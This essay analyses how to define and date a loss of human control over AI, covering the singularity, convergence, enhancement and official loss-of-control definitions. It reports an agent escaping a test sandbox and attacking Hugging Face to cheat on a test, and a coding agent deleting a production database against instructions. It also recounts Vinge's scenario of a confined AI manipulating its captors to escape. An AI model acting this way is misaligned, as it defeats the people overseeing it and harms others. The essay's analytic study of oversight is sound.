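# How to Tell Whether and When AI Has Escaped Human Control

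## What control means and the three markers

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Others denied this within days.

The singularity, in one common use of the word, is a point after which AI-driven change runs too fast for people to predict or control. The argument over whether it has come involves a more practical question, which is whether people still control the AI systems they build and, if they lost that control, whether anyone could tell that it had happened and when. People often cite two other developments as signs alongside the singularity: the convergence of human and machine abilities, and the enhancement of machines or people. None of these three terms has an agreed meaning, and there is little more agreement about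 "control".

### Control and its neighbours

Control here means people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system and have it comply. A driving instructor whose car has a second brake pedal has this kind of control. The instructor can tell the learner where to go, correct a wrong turn, and stop the car whatever the learner is doing. People forget about compliance because a brake pedal with a cut cable looks the same as one that works.

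Oversight is people's ability to see and understand what a system is doing. It differs from the ability to intervene: a baby monitor lets a parent hear a baby but not soothe it, and someone with a working off switch may not know when to press it. Without oversight, nobody can confirm that control exists, because an obedient system and one that only seems obedient look the same from outside.

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools so it can carry out long tasks by itself. If you ask a chatbot for a cheap flight to Lisbon, it gives advice. An agent given the same request searches, compares prices, fills in the booking form and, if the payment fails, tries another airline, without a person intervening between steps.

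A containment breach happens when a system leaves the environment that people set for it, whether or not they can still stop it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, the week before Altman's remark, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on the test. The breach was serious, but OpenAI could still shut the models down, so it was not a loss of control as the 2026 International AI Safety Report defines it. Under that definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

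*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of goals rather than an off switch. Control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided they would not be met anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless. A farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry, and so lacks control over being fed. To be in control, a person or institution must be able to set and change goals, and must maintain a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose own goals align with the main one.

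So people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some of its ability to reach its goals, even though no AI controls the court. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time, so anyone who adopts their wider definition will look for much earlier dates. Their observations that control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody in particular, at a particular level, also apply to the narrower definition. In the July breach, for example, the test's boundary failed, but the company could still end the test.

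### Four moments

The question "When did AI escape?" could refer to any of at least four events, which may be years apart: a capability appears, people lose control, the point of no return passes, and observers recognise what has happened.

A dangerous capability can emerge in steps, at different times. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) assigns separate timepoints to the steps by which a system becomes able to do catastrophic harm. The system starts to exist at t₀, knows enough for the task by t₁, has the necessary access by t₂, and can operate effectively by t₃. (The paper calls access "control", meaning the AI's control of resources, not people's control of the AI.) A system may know enough from the start, making t₁ the same as t₀, and still face deliberate, independently confirmed gates before it can act on that knowledge.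 A test that reveals dangerous knowledge therefore helps date only t₁, and the system may never reach t₂ or t₃.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap, G(t), as the consequential capabilities of AI at time t minus the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. This gap cannot be used to date the loss of control because, as the paper concedes, neither quantity has an agreed measure, and without a common unit no one can calculate when G(t) rises above zero. Nor does a widening gap by itself show that control has become inadequate. The paper adds that fairly limited systems can create hard control problems if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions, so people could lose control before AI outperforms them at everything.

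The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a loss of control, even if nothing visible has happened. A loaded tanker passes such a point when the distance to the rocks becomes shorter than the distance it needs to stop or turn, even if everything on the bridge is still calm. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses a popular image for this, the event horizon, which is the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. The image fits in one respect, because a traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. But in the usage the paper describes, the horizon stands for the arrival of a system capable of autonomous self-improvement. This defines the system's arrival as the point of no return. The two may turn out to coincide, but that has to be supported by an argument,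 not assumed in the definition.

The point of no return cannot come after the loss of control, and nobody can correctly report the loss before it happens. Recognition can come late or never, and a false alarm can come at any time. If the point of no return comes long before the loss, even an accurate announcement that people have lost control will come too late to help much, so a useful warning has to rest on earlier signs.

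There may also be no specific day on which humans lose control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the older picture, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not, with newer work in which the loss accumulates through drift and dependency, and it favors the newer work. If human influence shrinks step by step and no single event ends it, the date of the loss depends on where someone sets the threshold.

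### What a timing criterion needs

A timing criterion is a rule for deciding, from stated evidence, whether and when AI has crossed a threshold. It needs a defined threshold, observable evidence, a known error rate and someone to apply it. In a smoke alarm, these correspond to a set concentration of smoke, a sensor's reading, a known tendency to go off when there is no fire, and a person at home to hear it.

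*Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020) points out that few criteria exist for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and raises the question of how anyone would distinguish it from human-level AI that merely seems superintelligent to us. Loss of control, by contrast, has too many definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a case that one official definition covers and another leaves out.

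On evidence, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a sharp rule. Control of an agent is lost if, at some time t, the agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Forbidden thoughts and blocked attempts do not count. Two auditors with the same logs and the same list of authorised actions should arrive at the same t, a consistency that most proposals can't offer. However, the rule dates a much smaller event than the loss of control defined above. The July breach would very probably qualify, but a gradual loss in which people authorised every step would not, even if they had little influence left by the end.

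A marker can err by signalling a singularity that hasn't happened or by missing one that has. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, at which it grows to infinity. The paper recommends the strong definition as a protection against mistaking a non-singularity for a singularity. The strong definition does protect against that error, but it misses real singularities. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that physical law as now understood probably rules out unlimited speed and intelligence. If so, a marker that requires infinite intelligence will never be met, however far machine intelligence advances.

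Measuring either kind of error requires known cases. Smoke alarm makers can create them by lighting fires, but Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had validated their detection methods against real incidents of loss of control, because none had been confirmed. A detector that hasn't been tested on confirmed cases may still work well, but its users cannot know how often it would miss a real one.

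It is also hard to decide who should apply the criterion. Much of the most telling evidence, such as a model's internal logs, is held by the companies that build and host AI. Bollinger and colleagues doubt that laboratories and governments have enough incentive to monitor every model and share their findings, so they propose an international monitoring body independent of the developers. Such a body would be more credible, but it would have much less evidence to examine unless companies or regulators gave it access to the records.

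### Singularity, convergence, enhancement

A marker is an event or state that someone proposes as a sign that people have lost control. The singularity is the oldest of the three. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his late friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue. Writers usually credit the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam was summarising a conversation and did not specify which of them chose the word. His summary does not mention thinking machines. Vernor Vinge, the novelist who later made the term popular, supposed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind.

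In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that proviso, which is the most interesting part for dating a loss of control. Good treated the explosion and human control as separate matters, so an explosion could happen without people losing control. He also supported building the machine, and his paper opens by claiming that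 human survival depends on building it early.

The word "singularity" has since taken on several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster technical change with unpredictable results), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The philosopher David Thorstad describes it as a discontinuity in history after which the human future depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the training company Singularity University applies the word even to disruptions on the scale of digital photography displacing film. Some definitions include the loss of control. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the singularity as the point after which the development of AI is out of human hands and hard to predict. Under such a definition, the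 singularity can't serve as evidence that control has been lost, because an observer would have to establish the loss first to know that the singularity had arrived.

From here on, "singularity" means a proposed point after which AI-driven change is too fast for people to predict or control. People might lose control of the pace of change even with a working off switch for every system, because they could not keep up with the systems' combined effects.

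"Convergence" covers two different prospects. One is parity, which means that machines match people across a range of tasks. A claim of parity has to specify both the tasks and the standard. Chalmers defines human-level AI as matching the intelligence of an average person and the next level as exceeding that of the most intelligent person, and machines could reach those two standards years apart. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) objects that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a good objection to parity as a general verdict on intelligence, but it has much less force against parity on a named list of tasks. Chalmers had already shown that the argument for an intelligence explosion can rest on one specific capacity, such as programming ability,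 without a general measure of intelligence.

Merger means that people and machines become joined, so that the line between them blurs. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts, that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, so in this one forecast parity and merger lie sixteen years apart. Merger also strains the idea of control, which needs people on one side and a system on the other. ("Instrumental convergence" is a different idea again: the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.)

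Enhancement, too, can happen to machines or to people. Self-improvement means that AI does the work that makes later AI more capable, either by altering itself or by designing its successor. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Much of the dispute in July 2026 is about how broadly to define self-improvement. The University of Sydney article denies that current AI makes itself smarter, because a model never edits its own weights, the numbers fixed by training, while it runs. It acknowledges that models generate training data and write code for the systems around them, inside a loop that people start. Under the broader definition, AI already contributes to self-improvement this way, and the open question is how much.

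Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise people's own mental abilities. Some authors call it intelligence augmentation (IA). Chalmers lists possible methods, including genes, drugs, surgery, education and brain implants. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) finds the same ingredients (acceleration, discontinuity, superintelligence) in accounts of a singularity through amplified humans and through AI. Chalmers stipulates that a person with a computing implant counts as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be a greater-than-human AI. Here, that person is still an enhanced human, and merger begins only when nobody can say which part is the person and which is the machine. Of the three markers, only human enhancement could plausibly be a sign of continued human control, since people who think faster might keep control of their machines for longer.

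## Conceptual arguments about singularity, convergence and enhancement

A marker can date a loss of control only if the two occur at the same time. So for each marker we ask whether it could occur while people keep control, whether people could lose control without it, and whether an observer could date it. We can settle much of this by argument before measuring anything.

### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, available online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might "wake up" as a single intelligence,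 the link between person and computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. In all but the first, people are part of the superhuman intelligence, so Vinge's singularity might put some people above the rest rather than machines above everyone.

Vinge came to his limit of prediction through fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology would do. They had once set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into something unknowable in the near future. Vinge called it an opaque wall across the future. A novelist can describe a ship faster than any that exists, but can't write down the plans of a character who thinks better than the novelist does.

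Vinge also listed signs to watch for. Other creative people would run into the same difficulty as the writers. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a small and shrinking elite. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. More unusually, he described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up.

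Vinge's positive signs indicate progress toward the singularity, but that progress could stop short. Automation could take over increasingly skilled jobs for a long time without a superhuman mind ever emerging. The signs would build up over decades without showing when the singularity would happen, since Vinge expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers, who might only have been adjusting a few parameters in a model that had never done anything remarkable. In a later essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo excerpted, he thought one successful experiment could transform the world in hours, and pointed to how fast malicious code such as the Slammer worm had spread.

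Vinge did not think people could keep control of a machine like the one Good described. He wrote that it would be no more a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also argued against relying on confinement, by asking the reader to imagine being the prisoner. You are confined to your house, with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year for you is about half a minute for them, and sooner or later you come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set you free.

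Chalmers agrees that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world would almost certainly manage it. Watching the simulation lets information out, and a simulation that nobody can watch is useless. But he adds that the builders can slow the simulation down while they study other systems, which removes the speed advantage that Vinge gives his prisoner. Slowing it down does much less to contain a mind that is better and not just faster. Vinge expected such minds too, and illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which he doubted would reach any human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life. A singularity under human control is therefore not a contradiction, but the case for it is much stronger for the early stages than for the late ones.

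### A limit that moves

Suppose an observer can make useful predictions *h* years ahead, so that at time *t* their foresight ends at *t* + *h*. If *h* stays the same, that limit moves forward a year every year, and nobody ever reaches it. The claim that foresight ends at a fixed date *T* is much stronger. It requires *h* = *T* − *t*, so foresight has to shrink by a year for every year that passes. If *T* is to be a fact about the world and not about one forecaster, everybody's foresight has to shrink on that schedule.

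Vinge offered one measurement of something like *h*. In the mid-1960s he could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time felt more like eighteen months. He added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got old. This makes the measurement hard to interpret, because *h* would shrink if the forecaster slowed down, even if the world were not speeding up.

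*Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies, includes several objections to this. One contributor preferred the name "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving. The same contributor remarked that the singularity has already arrived for most people, since they have no working model of the society they live in. The economist Robin Hanson thought our view of the future fades into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than ending at a wall. Vinge had compared people facing posthuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas people have general language and can follow an explanation of a mind quite unlike their own. Another contributor pointed out that prediction has never required certainty, since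 predicting an election means giving the candidates unequal chances. The contributor added that physics will still rule out some futures, such as those with faster-than-light signals, however intelligent anyone becomes.

These replies work well against the claim that the future after a singularity is unknowable. They work less well against a worry about speed, because an explanation that takes a week to absorb is of little use if its subject changes every day.

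Vinge (2010) notes in *The Technological Singularity* that people who hope to enhance themselves suppose the singularity might look as navigable to them as past technological revolutions, if they grow smarter along with the technology. On the same day, then, an enhanced person could be able to predict what comes next while someone else could not. A date for the limit of prediction therefore means little until someone specifies whose limit it is, for which predictions, and how far ahead.

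Even a well-dated limit would not settle whether people can control AI. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, while astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it. A controller needs to notice and correct errors before they do lasting harm, which depends more on quick reactions than on foresight. So people might keep control of AI systems whose discoveries they could not have predicted. They might also lose control slowly and predictably, by handing over one decision after another until taking them back would be too disruptive.

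### Eden's three ingredients

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, divides the idea of a singularity into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, though writers choose different ones, from computations per dollar to economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which may last a few hours in some accounts and decades in others. Superintelligence is the level at which ordinary measures of intelligence, such as IQ tests, become meaningless.

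Acceleration is the easiest of these to measure but the least informative, because it has gone on for a very long time and doesn't point to a particular date. A discontinuity could be dated to the day if it lasted hours, but only to a generation if it lasted decades. Superintelligence, as Eden defines it, begins beyond the range that tests can measure. A test with a maximum score can show that a system has reached the top of its range, but it can't distinguish among systems above that level.

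It is also possible to accept some ingredients of the singularity and reject others. Eden discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier emergence of other complex systems. If Chaisson is right, the process has no special moment that could be dated. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* made a similar division into Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Neither list includes control. The contributor asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, people should say that there was no singularity or that Vinge was mistaken about its nature. The contributor called this a purely verbal question, and it is, but two people who answer it differently will disagree about whether there is any event to date.

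### The view from an exponential curve

Much of the case that a singularity is under way rests on how steep progress looks. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth objects that from any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead seems impossibly steep and the path behind seems flat. The impression of being at a critical point is therefore not evidence of one.

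The reason is that an exponential keeps its shape when someone rescales it. Take a quantity that doubles every year, so that *y*(*t*) = *y*₀ · 2^*t*. An observer in year *s* naturally judges change against the present level, which means dividing by *y*(*s*). The view from there to a point τ years away is

*y*(*s* + τ) / *y*(*s*) = 2^τ,

and *s* has dropped out. Five years ahead, the quantity is 32 times its present value; five years back, it was about 3 percent of it. That is as true in year 2 as in year 40. Someone who redraws the chart every year, stretching the vertical axis to fit the newest value, will draw the same picture every time, with a sharp bend just before the present. Kurzweil called this bend the "knee in the curve". On a true exponential the axis creates the knee, and on a logarithmic axis the curve becomes a straight line with no bend anywhere.

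Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. The argument for an explosion is therefore interesting only for measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

The choice of quantity matters too. The contributor who proposed the "Concept Horizon" noticed that people watch whichever quantity is about to peak. They watched population first, then energy use, expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. Each in its time made all of history look like preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

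Seth's objection rules out the shape of the curve as evidence, but we can still compare the curve with a fixed quantity. Suppose a company's reviewers can check 10,000 lines of AI-written code a day, and its AI systems now produce 1,000 lines a day and double their output every year. Output exceeds review capacity after about three years and four months. Rescaling the axes doesn't change that date, because both lines rescale together. However, the date marks a failure of oversight, which slow, steady growth would also eventually produce.

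He also thinks that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Even this is doubtful, because a pure exponential's past looks equally flat from any later year, and no year in it is special. Some faster-growing equations do contain a special date. Hindsight would help if growth had changed its form, or if later observers looked at something other than growth, such as records of who could still stop which systems.

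### Parity without a ladder

In the University of Sydney article, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object to a single scale of intelligence on the grounds that human intelligence belongs to a living body, which learns continuously by acting and gets its goals from having to eat, sleep and belong somewhere. A model has no body and no stake in anything. Its training covered more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, but between prompts it is a static mathematical object.

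In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller makes a similar complaint in mathematical terms. Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension, so that all intelligent agents can be ranked in a single order. But if we score two agents on a list of tasks, one indisputably ranks above the other only if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. If one is better at drafting contracts and the other at folding laundry, we can't rank them without deciding how much each task counts.

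Any date for parity has this problem. If machines match people at contracts in year 3, at programming in year 5 and at laundry in year 20, parity comes in year 3 if it requires any one task and in year 20 if it requires all of them. An average can put it almost anywhere in between, depending on the weights. Live Science quotes Seth taking the strict view that the singularity has to be good at everything. Eden considered a proposed solution, a universal measure of intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It depends on a measure of complexity that is hard and perhaps impossible to establish, and it gives the same agent a high score in one environment and a low score in another.

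All this counts against parity as a marker, but it is no reason to think control is secure. Control over a system depends on how that system fares against particular people and barriers, and a few abilities may decide the outcome: finding flaws in software, copying itself to other machines, persuading people, and hiding what it is doing. A system with those abilities could escape control even if it were worse than humans at other tasks.

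The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates this, even on the most modest account of what happened. Riemer and Peter blame OpenAI's poor security and see no emerging superintelligence. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, similarly told Live Science that the company had not properly sealed its test environment, whereas he and his colleagues had designed a system behind double firewalls for confidential health service data. If they are right, a fairly limited system and faulty containment were enough for a breach. When people lose control then depends as much on the quality of the containment as on the ability of the system. They could lose control of a system on the day somebody misconfigures a network, even if the AI itself has not changed.

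AI can also reach parity with humans without any loss of human control. Hospital managers direct surgeons who know far more medicine than they do, partly because surgeons need a salary and a licence and can be taken to court. These constraints might not apply to a machine of equal skill.

### Merger and the question of who controls

An older use of "convergence" is more modest. In a 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge used "converging technologies" to mean the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. These fields can be combined for decades without anyone losing control of AI, so their convergence can't be used to date a loss of control. They are, however, the fields that a merger of people and machines would draw on.

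In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected that merger to be gradual. He thought implants would take over more and more of the brain's work, increasing the nonbiological share of a person's thinking over the years, and that most people would not copy themselves into a computer in one step. He expected future machines to be human-like even without biology, and to go on representing human civilization. In this account, people stay in control as they become less biological.

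Whether that is reassuring depends on who counts as the controller. A supervisor might have an implant that does 5 percent of her thinking, then 50 percent, then 99. If she orders a machine to stop while the implant's share is 5 percent, a person has clearly stopped it. At 99 percent, most of the thinking behind the order happened in a device that a company made and may update overnight. Vinge passes on the novelist David Brin's suggestion that the computer part supply processing power and the organic part supply desires and goals. Under that division, she stays in charge however little of the thinking she does, provided that her goals begin with her. They may not, because a device that selects the options she considers can also shape her goals.

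A more practical test is who can change the implant's software and whether she can refuse. She has lost some control if the manufacturer can change it and she can't refuse, even if the implant does only 5 percent of her thinking. At 50 percent, she may still have control if she can inspect the software, correct it and switch it off. Because the share of machine thinking doesn't determine whether she has control, people could merge with machines and keep control, or lose it without any implants.

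Eventually, there may be no distinct individuals whose control we could assess. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Müller notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI may help dissolve the clearly defined individual person. As Chin and colleagues insisted, control always belongs to somebody. A merger of this kind would make it impossible to identify who that is, even if the amount of control stayed the same.

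Kurzweil's date of 2045 does not solve this problem. He reached it by extrapolating the growth of computing power, which predicts only when a certain amount of hardware will exist, and Müller points out that equating intelligence with processing power is a weak argument. If the proportion of a person that is machine rises from 5 to 99 percent, there is no particular day on which she stops being human.

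### Independence as the test

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) proposes a test for whether something is posthuman, regardless of its intelligence. He defines the Wide Human as the network of people and the languages, cities, domesticated animals, institutions and machines they live with. Something belongs to this network as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to it in some degree, as mobile phones and toothbrushes do. A descendant of the network, whether biological, manufactured or a mixture, becomes posthuman when technical change takes it out of the network, so that it can function and replicate by itself. Anything descended from it is posthuman too. A simple machine would pass this test if it could maintain and copy itself in the wild, but a highly intelligent one running on a rented server would fail because it still depends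 on the network.

The thesis became a chapter of *Posthuman Life* (Roden, 2014), which discusses posthuman futures at length. *Disconnection at the limit* (Roden, 2018) describes the separation as independence of action, which raises the awkward question of what counts as an agent. Roden doubts that analysing the concept can answer that question.

The test is attractive for dating an escape because investigators can trace supplies. Roden observed in 2013 that people had to build and maintain AI systems and that human equipment had to power them. People still make the chips, run the power stations and replace failed parts. But supply records show only what a system uses. The sure way to find out what it could do without is to cut off its supplies.

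An AI system's dependence on people is also a poor guide to whether it obeys them. A system might escape everyone's direction while running on electricity that nobody dares to switch off because hospitals use the same supply. People would then lose control long before the system became independent of them. Conversely, a probe that repairs and copies itself on a distant moon could be independent and still obey every radio command. Independence does remove one way of regaining control, which is to cut off the system's power and parts, so it bears more on whether a loss of control is reversible than on when it began.

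Roden gives little reason to expect that disconnection would have a precise date or come with early warning. It might happen gradually, as when one species separates from another, and some beings might stay partly connected. He also thinks it would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that it would arise from a process over time and that nobody could infer it from the starting conditions. People would have to see it happen once before they could recognise the causes of a second case. If the loss of control were irreversible, that knowledge might come too late to use.

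### Tools that make better tools

Crowcroft accepts that people are slowly reaching the point where AI improves mainly by coding and optimising itself, but he doesn't find this remarkable. He told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked with flint and iron, and that programmers have long done the same with compilers, debuggers and optimisers.

Compilers are a good test of his point. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and many compilers can translate their own code. If a programmer feeds such a compiler its own source, it produces a working compiler, perhaps a faster one. After one or two repeats, the result stops changing. The improvement came from a programmer's idea, and the compiler won't improve further without another. A system that also came up with new ideas might keep improving.

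Chalmers defines this difference precisely. Let *G*(*x*) measure some ability of a system *x*, such as programming, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest *G* of any system that *x* can create. The ability is self-amplifying, starting from human beings, if two conditions hold. First, people must be able to build a system with more of the ability than they have, so that *G*′ is greater than *G*. Second, among the systems that follow, any increase in *G* must bring at least a proportional increase in *G*′. If each generation multiplies *G* by 1.1, fifty generations multiply it by about 117. A compiler that can only reproduce itself does not amplify its ability, because its *G*′ equals its *G*.

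Critics mostly attack the second condition. Chalmers himself considers a series in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5, and so on, which compounds to a total gain of about 21 percent and then levels off. Hanson observed in 1998 that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, because the design problems got harder as the engineers got better. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. But Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people, or the machines themselves, may choose not to build the next system.

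Whether taking people out of the loop changes the kind of process or just its speed depends on which jobs they give up. Somebody has to propose changes, test them, decide whether to adopt them and be ready to call a halt. If AI takes over the proposing and testing, people still make the decisions, though they may struggle to keep up. If it takes over the adopting and halting as well, people have given up control, even if improvement continues at the old pace. Riemer and Peter take some comfort from the fact that people still start the loop, but starting it matters least for control, because people can start a process that they can't then steer or stop.

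AI could improve itself a great deal under human control if people had to approve each new generation. Chalmers describes such a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give each early system a strong aversion to creating successors, and people study it before they permit the next. He admits that this is very far from foolproof. Loss of control also does not require self-improvement, since people could fail to contain a fixed model that is already good enough at the few skills needed to escape.

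Watching self-improvement would also be an unreliable way to date the loss of control. Suppose *H* is an ability that people fear, such as the ability to take over the world, which is one of Chalmers's examples. His argument requires only that for any level of *H*, some level of *G* is high enough to guarantee it. He doesn't specify how high, and nobody knows. An observer could therefore measure programming ability precisely and still not know whether the dangerous ability had arrived. An AI might also have that ability before it could use it. One of Vinge's critics in 1998 expected a superintelligence to need money, experiments and the cooperation of slow institutions, and so predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".

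### Enhanced people as controllers

An obvious response to faster machines is to make their supervisors faster too. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. In 1993, he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and building decision aids in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

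Vinge had hoped that enhancing humans would be a clearly safer path, but he concluded that he could not promise this. A reader of his draft warned that enhancing individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people had evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced human one. In his 2010 notes, he still thought that abrupt and extreme enhancement would not be especially safe, though gradual enhancement might be better. Chalmers is more hopeful because he thinks enhanced people would probably keep basic human values, whose faults we at least understand.

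Even if the values remain stable, the supervisors still have to keep up with the machines. Chalmers expects the speed and architecture of brains to limit enhancement, so that any enhancement that keeps a biological core is at best a first stage. To match nonbiological systems in the long run, he thinks, people would probably have to give up that core altogether. Supervisors who keep their brains would therefore fall behind. Replacing their brains would let them keep pace, but it would raise the same question about who is in control that merger did.

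They might avoid the choice for a while, because checking is often easier than doing. Most people can verify a finished sudoku in a minute, including many who could never have solved it. Modest enhancement might therefore keep people in control of much more capable systems, as long as those systems do work that someone can check.

The help may not be independent, however. A supervisor who reads a machine's logs through an AI summary or an implant relies on a second system that also needs supervision. If both systems run on the same underlying model, they may miss the same problems, and her approval adds less assurance than it appears to. Enhancement can also keep AI under human control while excluding most people from that control. If only a few hundred enhanced people can follow and correct what AI systems do, the strict definition of a loss of control is not met, but everyone else has about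 as little say as they would if it were.

An investigator could find the date of the supervisor's implant in a hospital record. It would be much harder to find out when she began to approve whatever the implant recommended, unless somebody had kept testing her judgement with it switched off.

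## Definitions of loss of control in laws and expert reports

A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after its user told it to change nothing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the case to compare two official definitions. Nobody disputes what the agent did, but the incident was arguably a loss of control under the EU's definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, and was not one under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

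### How hard recovery has to be

The International AI Safety Report is an evidence review for governments, written by experts from many countries. Its 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the second condition, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

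Suppose an AI system is running on servers that nobody can reach. On Monday, its developers see no way to stop it. On Wednesday, an engineer discovers that every copy depends on one licence server, which she can switch off. The 2025 wording depends on what people know, so under it they had lost control by Monday and had a clear path to regaining it by Wednesday. Recovery was never impossible, because the licence server was there all along. Whether recovery was extremely costly depends on what else would stop working. If half the country's hospitals used the same licence server, it might be extremely costly even after the engineer's discovery.

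Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 wording left it unclear whether a situation counted as loss of control if recovery was possible but very costly. The new wording includes such cases but sets no threshold for "extremely costly".

The 2026 report also focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control. It mentions passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily, only in a footnote. For active loss to occur, AI systems must be capable of undermining control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. If all three conditions are necessary, active loss can't begin until the last one is met, which might be the day an administrator grants a system internet access, years after the system became capable of misusing it. The report warns that even if experts agreed on thresholds for individual capabilities,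 it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed them, because the capabilities could interact in poorly understood ways.

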